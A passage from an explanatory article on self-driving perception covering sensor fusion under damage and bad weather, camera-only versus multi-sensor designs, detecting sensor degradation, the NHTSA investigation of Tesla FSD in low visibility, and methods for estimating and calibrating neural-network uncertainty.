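Within each sensor's data, VG-SAF multiplies the features in a cell by exp(−ηV), where η is a positive constant learned in training, so more uncertain cells count for less. It also uses V to set the relative weights of the camera and lidar. It bases these weights on each sensor's less uncertain cells, so that a small patch of mud does not lower the weight of the whole camera. The final part of the network turns the merged features into a path and an overall uncertainty figure for that path.

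This follows the idea of inverse-variance weighting, but V mainly measures simulated damage. It is not a variance in square metres, so a planner cannot convert it directly into a safety margin.

Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. TransFuser, an established driving network, learns how to merge camera and lidar features but does not estimate their reliability.

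| Fusion method | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Fixed equal weights did worst throughout, as expected from the snow example. With a damaged camera and an intact lidar, they scored even lower than a network that drove on the damaged camera alone, which scored 18.4. That gap is smaller than the spread between runs, so it may be due to chance.

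VG-SAF's lead over TransFuser is larger, but its cause is less certain. Tao and colleagues trained all the networks on the same driving data but don't specify whether the others also trained on the simulated faults. If they didn't, some of the lead may come from that extra training. The comparison also leaves out the scores with undamaged sensors and the score of a lidar-only network when the camera is damaged. Without the lidar-only score, it is hard to tell whether VG-SAF does better than switching off the damaged sensor.

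VG-SAF is also far from safe, since it lost about half its points to infractions. Each fault lasted the whole route, so the test did not cover a sensor that fails suddenly mid-manoeuvre. The lidar map reached only 32 metres ahead, and a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needs all of that distance to stop.

Dividing trust between the camera and the lidar has a weakness when both are damaged. As Tao and colleagues increased the damage to both, the weight on the lidar fell sharply and the weight on the camera rose, although the camera was getting worse too. The shares of trust add up to one, so they can show that the camera is better than the lidar but not that both are bad. VG-SAF relies on its overall uncertainty figure to show that, and a planner would have to act on it. When a signal disappears completely, the estimates for individual cells are no longer informative, and Tao and colleagues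 recommend a separate sensor-health check or a fallback.

### What radar adds in bad weather

Cameras and lidar both work less well in fog and snow, so neither is a good backup for the other in those conditions. In *Radar2Plan*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined whether radar's resistance to weather leads to better planning. They used real recordings from "4D" radar, which measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and speed towards or away from the car. They trained four types of planner on each of seven combinations of camera, radar and lidar.

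Each planner predicted the recorded vehicle's path over the next six seconds. A planner's error is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. One dataset, DSERT-RoLL, covers urban and suburban driving in fog, light and heavy rain, and light and heavy snow. Across four planners and these five kinds of weather, radar alone had a smaller error than cameras alone in 19 of 20 comparisons. In heavy snow, radar's error was between 6 and 16 metres smaller. Adding radar to the cameras also reduced the error in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

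In the second dataset, which comes from lorries, radar beat cameras in clear weather too, so fog and snow cannot fully explain its advantage. Across all conditions, radar's average error was about 2 metres, compared with 5.5 to 7 for cameras and 6 to 12 for lidar. Radar may have done better partly because it measures speed directly, and a forecast that is wrong by 1 m/s produces an average error of about 3 metres over six seconds. This is only a guess, since the planners also received the lorry's own speed.

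The cameras were also at a disadvantage, because Yao and colleagues shrank the images to 192 by 288 pixels and passed them through a small image network that they did not retrain for driving. Tesla's cameras record about 90 times as many pixels, so *Radar2Plan* is weak evidence of how far a camera-only car could get with a network built for the purpose. The researchers also trained each planner only once per combination of sensors, so differences of 10 or 20 centimetres may be due to chance.

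The test is "open-loop", which means that the vehicle does not follow the predicted path. It therefore cannot show whether a small error would grow if the car did follow that path, or whether the car would hit anyone. It also counts a safe path as an error if the human driver chose a different one. The test may also overrate a sensor that misses important information. Radar cannot detect that a traffic light is red, but a planner that receives the vehicle's recent motion can detect that the driver has begun to brake and predict that the braking will continue. If the radar planner were driving, it might never start to brake.

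### Failures that share a cause

Suppose each of two sensors fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's failures come from an event that disables both. The chance of losing both is then about

0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

which is 100 times higher. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week would lose both sensors on a trip about once every two weeks, instead of once in four years.

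If each of two sensors has a chance p of failing, and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing both is roughly βp + p². When p is small, the first term dominates. A third sensor doesn't reduce that term if the same event disables all three. Making each sensor ten times more reliable cuts the risk of a double failure only tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if failures were independent. Engineers therefore gain a lot by reducing β, for example by giving the sensors separate power supplies and mounting them in different places.

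Using different kinds of sensor also reduces β, because low sun blinds a camera but leaves lidar and radar almost unaffected. It does not bring β to zero, because slush can cover all three, and they may share a clock, a computer or a calibration file. If one network merges all the data, a flaw in that network affects the data from every sensor.

A common cause can correlate the errors of several sensors without breaking any of them. Suppose two cameras each estimate a distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.71 metres. If the same rain smears both lenses and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 0.95 metres. A car that assumes the errors are independent will then overestimate the accuracy of the combined estimate.

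The test in which VG-SAF drove with both sensors damaged comes closest to this problem, but Tao and colleagues sampled the camera and lidar faults independently. A snowstorm would affect both sensors in related ways, and the damage could get worse over time.

A second sensor can also replace the first only for tasks it can do itself. In the CARLA simulator, the lidar-only network often ran red lights on routes where it could follow the road. A car may have two sensors that measure distance but only one that recognises traffic lights, so an engineer has to check redundancy separately for each thing the car must detect.

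### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

Tesla began dropping radar from its new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and now relies on eight cameras. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to the Chinese commentary *特斯拉被困纯视觉* ("Tesla trapped by pure vision"; Eastland, 2026). The main reasons Tesla gives for using only cameras are that sensors conflict, extra ones cost money, and cameras are sufficient with enough training data.

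Elon Musk made the argument about conflict in August 2025. Lidar and radar reduce safety, he wrote, because of "sensor contention", and he asked: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Teslarati reports the exchange, which began with a comment from Uber's chief executive.)

When the lidar and camera disagree, the car can use probability theory to combine their reports, without a fixed rule that favours either sensor. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a person at a certain spot before the car consults its sensors. The lidar reports a person there. Assume that it detects 90% of people and raises a false alarm at 1% of empty spots, so its report multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the probability to about 48%. The camera reports nothing. By day and at close range it might miss only 1% of people, so the lack of a detection divides the odds by about 100 and leaves a probability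 of 0.9%. At night, the best clear-day detector that Mahin and colleagues tested missed 64% of the labelled people. With a camera that poor, the lack of a detection lowers the probability only to about 37%, so the car should brake.

Musk's worry describes what happens when the weights are wrong. The snow example, the equal-weight network in CARLA, and MoME without its router all do worse with a second source than with one. *Radar2Plan* also reports real cases. Adding radar to lidar raised one planner's error on DSERT-RoLL from 2.5 to 3.3 metres. Adding cameras to radar raised the error in seven of eight comparisons across the two datasets, which weakens Tesla's case because the harmful extra sensor was the camera.

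But good fusion usually helps. Park and colleagues also compared published detectors on the real rain and night recordings in nuScenes. In rain, camera-only detectors scored 30 to 44, while detectors that combined cameras with lidar scored 68 to 72. At night, the camera-only detectors scored 12 to 21 and the combined ones 37 to 45. The camera-only detectors were older and all were trained on a small public dataset, so Tesla's network should do better. Still, the results contradict the idea that a second type of sensor generally makes perception worse.

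Tesla said that Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar kept or improved their active safety ratings, as Thubron reports in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*, but those ratings are for cars with a driver. Conventional car radar of that period also gave little or no information about height, so it could confuse a bridge over the road with a stopped lorry. A car whose radar makes it brake for bridges may well be safer without it, but that is weak evidence about the 4D radar in Yao and colleagues' tests. Tesla's engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar (Electrek, 2025).

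Musk also said sensor contention is why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways". Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

The argument about cost is stronger. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* estimates that a mature American robotaxi market would need millions of vehicles, so any saving per car adds up. Lidar was very expensive when Tesla decided against it, and Musk has criticized its price for years. The cost gap has since narrowed. In the exchange with Musk, Uber's chief executive put the price of a solid-state lidar at $500. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) cites secondhand information that a complete Waymo vehicle will soon cost about $60,000, and puts Tesla's advantage at roughly $20,000. If a robotaxi lasts 200,000 miles, that saves 10 cents a mile.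 This is a commercial advantage, but it has no bearing on which car is safer.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argued in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that because people drive with their eyes, the cameras must already capture enough information, and the remaining problem is to extract it. To help with that, Tesla uses driving data from its customers' cars. He estimated that the fleet can generate 500 years of driving every day, from which Tesla selects rare events such as a car skidding into a barrier. He showed a Tesla that began braking before the car ahead had crashed.

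Such data should help with unexpected objects and erratic drivers, and it can reduce the losses from training only on clear days. No amount of it can recover what glare or a dirty lens hides from the camera. In October 2026, Musk said that pets, which are hard to see in the dark, limit Tesla's robotaxi service at night, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that sensing is no longer a problem.

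Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras can roughly match a human driver. But in a talk covered by Electrek, he argues that a driverless car should be much safer than a person, and that with weak sensors the improvement levels off too early. He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was almost blank but lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a branch stuck to a Waymo car and the wipers could not remove it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Waymo chose these examples, so they show that other sensors can help in such cases, but not how often they do. Dolgov's colleague Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net" in extreme weather.

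Waymo's crash record looks better than Tesla's, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the sensors. Electrek, which openly takes Waymo's side, cites Waymo's figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles. Electrek puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board, but this figure covers crashes in general, not just those causing serious injuries. The companies also differ in their maps, software, service areas and years of experience. Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles unsupervised, far too few to measure how often serious injuries occur.

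I think the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either company's. Well-designed fusion helps a car detect things in the dark and in bad weather, and can let it keep driving after some failures. No test shows that a camera-only car must be unsafe in good light. Tesla can reduce its risk by keeping its cars off the road in conditions they can't handle, but this protects passengers only if the conditions are known before the trip begins. If spray or low sun blinds the cameras halfway through, a driverless Tesla has no other type of sensor to help it find a safe place to stop.

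## Detecting that the car can no longer see well enough

Degradation detection is a car's check on whether its own sensors still see well enough to drive. A car that loses its view mid-trip can slow down or look for a place to stop only if it detects the loss. The car must determine whether it would still detect an obstacle within its stopping distance, which is 32 metres at 50 km/h on a wet road. No sensor measures this ability directly, so the car has to infer it from other signs.

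### Checks on the raw signal

The simplest checks look for data that a working sensor could not produce. If no frame arrives on time, the camera, its cable or its software has failed. A crashed camera driver may keep resending the last good frame. Software can catch this by comparing frames, because electronic noise makes every real frame slightly different.

Dirt on a camera takes several seconds to detect. While the car is moving, the scene moves across the image, so a patch that hardly changes over that time is probably mud or a drop of water. This check doesn't work when the car is stopped at a red light, and it can mistake a clear sky for dirt because the sky hardly changes either. Software can also detect glare by counting pixels at their maximum value, and blur or fog by measuring the contrast between neighbouring pixels. But a clean image of a snow-covered field also has little contrast,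 so a threshold strict enough to catch fog may reject that image too.

Software can detect a blocked lidar window by counting echoes, because the blockage leaves a wedge of the scan with no points. Snow can make this count misleading. In the Michigan scans that Yang and Bos studied, flakes produced up to 28% of the points, enough to hide a drop in echoes from the road. A worn laser may also pass the test in clear air, where it still returns plenty of points. An operator could detect the wear by measuring the strength of the echo from the same wall at the depot every night.

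A sensor that delivers plausible but wrong data passes all of these checks. For example, a camera that has slipped by one degree still produces images as sharp as before.

### Empty road or blind camera

When the perception system detects nothing ahead, the road may be empty or the camera may be blind. Suppose a camera is blind 0.1% of the time, and the system always detects nothing when the camera is blind and half the time when it works. Detecting nothing then raises the probability that the camera is blind only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. If the car raised an alarm every time it detected nothing, almost all of the alarms would be false.

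The car can also test its camera by looking for objects that should be there. Suppose its map shows signposts ahead, and a working camera detects each one 95% of the time. A blind camera always misses them, so each miss multiplies the odds of blindness by 20. If the probability of blindness starts at 0.2%, it rises to about 4% after one miss and 94% after three in a row.

That calculation assumes that a working camera's misses are independent, but all three could have the same cause. Roadworks may have removed the posts, or the car may have misjudged its position and be looking in the wrong place. A car without a detailed map can look for the road surface and lane markings instead, but snow may cover both.

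Detecting a landmark also doesn't prove that the car would detect a person at the same distance. In the earlier fog example, lidar could detect a pale van at 48 metres but a person in a dark coat at only 35. If the car sets its detection range to 45 metres because it detected a pale signboard at that distance, it will overestimate how far away it can detect the person.

### Comparing sensors with each other and with the recent past

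Two sensors that measure the same thing can check each other, provided the car knows how much they normally differ. In the earlier example, a lidar reading of 50 metres had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and a radar reading of 52 metres had one of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of

√(0.2² + 1²) = 1.02 metres

The gap between healthy sensors' measurements has a standard deviation of about 1 metre, so it reaches 2 metres or more about 5% of the time. At ten measurements a second, an alarm set at 2 metres would go off every two seconds on average. Averaging ten measurements reduces the standard deviation to 0.32 metres, if the errors are independent from one measurement to the next. A steady gap of 2 metres then stands out clearly within a second.

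A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. A third sensor can break the tie, but a majority vote is risky when two of the sensors share a weakness. In fog, the camera and the lidar may both miss a stopped lorry that the radar detects, and the vote would then discard the only correct reading.

Fraunhofer IKS's *CONTROL* describes a German project that uses such conflicts to measure risk. The institute is developing sensor fusion that measures in real time how much lidar, camera and radar disagree and adjusts the car's driving accordingly, for example by slowing down. The car can then respond without first deciding which sensor is right. Fraunhofer IKS argues that existing safety analysis covers only clearly identifiable faults, whereas sensors can give conflicting readings even when they all work as designed. Measuring disagreement will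 not reveal a danger that all the sensors miss. The project runs from October 2025 to September 2028 and has not yet published results on how well the measure predicts danger.

A car can also compare its current view with what it saw a moment ago. If a vehicle it was tracking 40 metres ahead disappears within a tenth of a second, that is evidence that a sensor has stopped working properly, unless the vehicle turned onto another road or something came between them. A tracker that deletes the vehicle after a few missed frames loses this evidence. The comparison doesn't help if the car never detected the vehicle, and it may miss fog that thickens slowly, because each view closely resembles the one before.

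### Trained estimates of visibility

A neural network can learn to estimate visibility from many weak cues, such as the halo around a street lamp or the distance at which lane markings fade. Developers can train it on artificially degraded data, as Tao and colleagues did for VG-SAF. They can also fit a test car with lidar and record which objects the lidar detects but the camera misses. Either way, the network learns about the kinds of degradation in its training data, so if that data contains fog and mud but no dust storms, it may rate a dust storm as good visibility.

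Vision-language models, which some developers already use to interpret unusual scenes, have been trained on far more varied images. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models recognise what bad weather hides from each sensor. The models answered more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions based on real recordings made in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. They were given camera images, along with lidar and radar data drawn as overhead maps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two general models and for Alpamayo 1.5, which is built for driving.

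| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well can this sensor observe the object? | 43.6 | 54.5 | 12.2 |
| Which sensor observes it most reliably? | 19.4 | 27.7 | 8.2 |
| Are the sensors consistent with each other? | 59.4 | 82.4 | 26.5 |
| Where is the main risk? | 53.3 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Is this path safe? | 54.5 | 72.3 | 42.5 |
| What should the car do when it cannot see well? | 92.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

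The labels for how well a sensor observes an object have three levels (fully, partly or not at all), so random guessing would score about 33%. GPT-5 did only somewhat better. Alpamayo did much worse, which suggests that it had trouble with the format of the test as well as with the weather. Yet most of the models chose the cautious action over 90% of the time. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models know they should be careful but don't fully understand what is dangerous. That conclusion may give the models too much credit, because the questions about what to do concern situations that call for caution. A model that always recommends caution could score close to 100% without recognising bad visibility at all.

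Weather alone does not explain the low scores, because GPT-5 scored higher at judging visibility in sleet (53.6%) and snow (48.2%) than in normal weather (39.6%). It did worst on radar, so it may struggle to read radar maps. Gemini's lead is also hard to interpret, because Yan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to refine the visibility labels and questions before people checked them. Both companies have newer models than the ones tested.

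Yan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on similar questions, first in normal weather and then in bad weather. Its average score on the three questions about what the sensors can observe rose from 43.7% to 65.3%, which is still far too low for a model to serve as a car's only check on its sensors.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if dangerous degradation is rare. Suppose such degradation occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving. A detector catches 99% of cases and raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours it raises 0.99 correct alarms on average and 10 false ones, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

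0.99 / (0.99 + 10) = 9%

One false alarm per 100 hours is already a demanding target. A detector that checks the sensors ten times a second makes 3.6 million checks in that time. If one check in 1,000 wrongly reported a problem, the detector would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector then misses more real cases. In an invented example, one million hours of driving contain 1,000 cases of dangerous degradation.

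| Cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Missed cases per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 per 10 hours | 1% | 1 |
| 99% | 1 per 100 hours | 9% | 10 |
| 90% | 1 per 1,000 hours | 47% | 100 |
| 50% | 1 per 10,000 hours | 83% | 500 |

The best setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If 9% of alarms are correct, responding to them is worthwhile as long as driving on with bad sensors does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless response. A slight reduction in speed easily meets that condition. An emergency stop on a motorway may not, because the stop can itself cause a crash.

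The weather also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. On a foggy morning, dangerous degradation might occur once in 10 hours instead of once in 1,000, and 91% of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. A car can therefore use the forecast, or reports from other cars nearby, to decide how seriously to take an alarm.

For someone who uses the system an hour a day, this detector raises a false alarm about every 100 days, while dangerous degradation occurs about once every three years. By the time it does, the driver may have looked up ten times and found nothing wrong, and has good reason to expect another false alarm. The manufacturer can make the warning quieter so that it annoys drivers less, but they are then more likely to miss it.

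A driverless ride service has no driver to ignore false alarms, so each one affects the service. If 3,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day, the same detector produces 300 false alarms a day and about 30 correct ones. Stopping for every alarm would leave hundreds of cars a day standing in traffic for no reason. The alarms would also come in clusters, because a bank of fog affects every car that enters it. Staff who can handle 330 alarms spread over a day may not cope with 100 in ten minutes. Unlike a private car, a car in a fleet can be checked against the others. If one car reports poor visibility on a street where ten others have just reported a clear view, the fault is probably in that car.

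Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms, but the car keeps moving in the meantime. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the problem and start braking. The car covers 90 metres in that time and another 64 while braking on a dry road. If the detector first waits two seconds to make sure that the glare is not a passing reflection, the total rises from 154 to 214 metres.

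### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public record of a degradation detector in use comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. On 17 October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. In one, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone.

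On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more incidents. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), focuses on whether FSD detects that its cameras have degraded and warns the driver in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

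Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. FSD either did not detect the degradation or warned the driver too late to react, and in each crash it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Comparing what the cameras see now with what they saw recently might catch a vehicle that disappears from view, but not one they never picked up.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed months late (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*).

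Tesla estimated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation does not explain why the other six would have been unaffected. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so the true number of relevant crashes may be higher.

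The nine crashes show that the detector can miss dangerous degradation, but not how often it does. NHTSA started from crashes, so its list leaves out trips on which an alert came in time and the driver took over. To calculate the share of cases the detector catches, the agency needs data that only Tesla has.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 24 requests dated 2 July, asks Tesla for the correct alarms, false alarms and misses of two detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks for the detectors' thresholds and the amount of fog, glare and dust in their training data. Tesla must also state which conditions its system cannot recognise, and how far away it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

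Several requests concern time. For each condition in which FSD hands over to the driver, the agency wants to know the interval

- from when the obstruction first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to keep driving
- from the initial detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until FSD switches off

For each crash, it also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. Engineers could use these figures to do the distance calculation above for real cars and check whether an attentive driver had enough room to respond.

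NHTSA also asks how Tesla balanced missed cases against false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and requests any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert. It also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including whether the change made the system miss more real hazards.

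In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency says the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Its contents are not public, so we can't tell from the title alone whether Tesla's engineers found cases in which radar would have helped.

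Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means the network receives raw sensor values instead of a processed image, it could recover detail that the processing removes, but not detail from a pixel that the sun has driven to its maximum or from behind a cloud of dust. The agency has asked for the tests and for the versions of FSD that use the method.

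NHTSA's investigation has a gap in how it treats darkness. The agency defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, and says that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. But the camera detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost more of their score at night than in fog, rain or snow. A system that checks for poor visibility could therefore satisfy the agency on glare, fog and dust and still fail to detect that the car is missing people in the dark.

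Drivers also need to know that they may have to step in. The letter cites a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether these claims are accurate. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, had earlier warned Tesla by email that encouraging drowsy drivers to use FSD could lead them to rely on it too much. Even an attentive driver may not notice every problem. Electrek's openly critical *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation between a camera's lens and its cover that the system sometimes fails to detect. The driver can still see clearly through the windscreen, so the view outside gives no sign of the fault.

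Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the changes to reduce false braking. The time intervals between detection, alert and handover were still due in August. As of early December, no reply from Tesla was public, and the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. NHTSA has to complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek says the agency typically takes up to 18 months, so it would finish by September 2027.

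Tesla began giving early users a new version of FSD in November 2026. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers, without giving a baseline. The new version can fill the car's screen with a computer-generated view of the street. If the cameras miss a vehicle ahead, that view will probably omit it too, and the driver will have to look through the windscreen to see it.

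## Estimating uncertainty about objects, including ones never seen before

A car can see an object clearly and still misidentify it. In the street scene, the planner needed the probability that the lump was a rock, which only perception can supply. Most neural networks attach a probability to every object they report, but Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that most are significantly overconfident. If a network reports "bag, 99%" for every pale lump, the planner has no reason to brake.

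### Poor data and missing experience

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or gaps in the data. A pedestrian 60 metres away in fog may appear as a few grey pixels, and a signpost could produce the same pixels. Training the network on more foggy images would not resolve this, because the image doesn't contain enough information to tell the two apart. Radar might help, and so would getting closer.

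Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. On a sunny day, a camera can capture an overturned lorry in sharp detail, but if every lorry in the training data was upright, the network has no basis for interpreting the exposed axles and pipes. More training can reduce this kind of uncertainty, provided the data includes overturned lorries.

Real cases often mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Some of the losses that Mahin and colleagues measured in rain and darkness were epistemic, because their detectors had trained only on images from clear days. Engineers can estimate how much of the loss is epistemic by adding rainy and dark images to the training data until the error stops falling. The remaining error is mostly aleatoric.

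Both kinds of uncertainty call for caution, but the epistemic kind is much harder to estimate. A network can learn how often a blurred shape turns out to be a person, because its training data can include thousands of labeled examples, but it cannot learn in the same way how often it will be wrong about things missing from that data.

### Ensembles, dropout and evidential networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. Each network processes the same image, and the car averages their probabilities. The networks tend to agree when the training data is enough to determine the answer, but they may disagree when it isn't.

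Entropy measures how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. The entropy of the averaged probability measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks measures the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two measures the epistemic part. In this invented example, four networks estimate the probability that something is an obstacle.

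| Object | The four estimates | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in fog | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Overturned lorry | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The averages are identical, so only the disagreement shows that the networks never learned about such lorries. The method fails if all four networks make the same mistake. For example, if they all classify the lorry's white roof as sky, the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero.

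Dropout sampling uses one network to imitate an ensemble. During training, developers switch off a random share of the network's units at each step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one. They normally stop doing this after training, but for dropout sampling they continue, running the same image through the network perhaps 20 times and measuring how much the answers vary. This takes less training and memory than an ensemble, but the variants tend to share mistakes because they come from one network.

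An evidential network produces its estimate in a single pass. For each of K classes it outputs an amount of evidence, e, which cannot be negative. The probability of a class and the overall uncertainty u are then

p = (e + 1)/S and u = K/S, where S is the sum of all the (e + 1) terms

With two classes and 50 units of evidence for each, both probabilities are 50% and u is 0.02, which would be right for the pedestrian in fog. With no evidence for either class, the probabilities are still 50% but u is 1, which would be right for the lorry. However, the network has to learn how much evidence to output. Training rewards it for giving sensible amounts on familiar images, but doesn't guarantee that it will output little evidence for an unfamiliar one.

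The table shows how much time these methods take with a network that needs 50 milliseconds per image. The last row covers conformal prediction, which adds an error range to the output of a trained network.

| Method | Time per image | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Ensemble of five, run in turn | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Dropout, 20 full passes | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m |
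| Dropout in the last tenth of the network only | 145 ms | 2.0 m |
| Evidential network | about 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Conformal prediction | about 50 ms | 0.7 m |

Five processors could run the ensemble in 50 milliseconds, but this would take more hardware and power. Restricting dropout to the last layers saves time because the car computes the earlier layers only once, but the samples then reflect only the uncertainty in those layers where dropout is applied.

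Manchingal and colleagues tried another single-network method on a small racing car that follows tracks marked with cones. Their "random-set" network can assign belief to a group of answers, such as "medium or hard left turn", without dividing that belief between the individual answers. It classified the road ahead correctly in 75.5% of test images, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one, which learns a range of plausible values for its internal weights. The test had only 184 images, so the random-set network classified just 14 more correctly than the ordinary one.

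The researchers also collected 268 deliberately confusing images showing fallen cones, randomly placed cones or ambiguous turns. The random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on these than on normal images, so the car could use high entropy as a signal to slow down. This is encouraging, although fallen cones on a familiar kind of track are much less surprising than an overturned lorry.

### Checking whether the probabilities are right

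To check calibration, engineers run the detector on labelled recordings, group its detections by predicted probability, and count how many in each group were correct. Here is an invented result for 10,000 detections.

| Detections | Average stated probability | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 72% |
| 7,000 | 97% | 91% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections:

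0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6 percentage points

The six-point gap matters because the planner bases its decisions on the detector's error rate, and in the largest group the detector is wrong three times as often as stated (9% instead of 3%).

A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a stated 97% becomes 91%, 80% becomes 72% and 60% becomes 57%, which nearly matches the table. Engineers choose the constant using one set of recordings and should check it on another. Temperature scaling adds almost no computing time.

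A detector that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day may look calibrated on average, so engineers need to check calibration separately for each condition that matters. These checks also cover only what the detector reported, because a pedestrian it missed completely has no stated probability to compare with the truth.

### A range with a guarantee, and how snow breaks it

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around each new estimate. Suppose a camera network estimates distances to other vehicles, and engineers compare 999 of its estimates with the true distances. They sort the errors by size. If the 950th smallest error is 1 metre, the car reports each new distance as the estimate plus or minus 1 metre.

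This range will contain the true distance at least 95% of the time if new cases resemble the calibration cases. A new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking of all the errors, old and new, so it has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the 950 smallest. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the network doesn't have to be accurate, though the range will be wider if it isn't.

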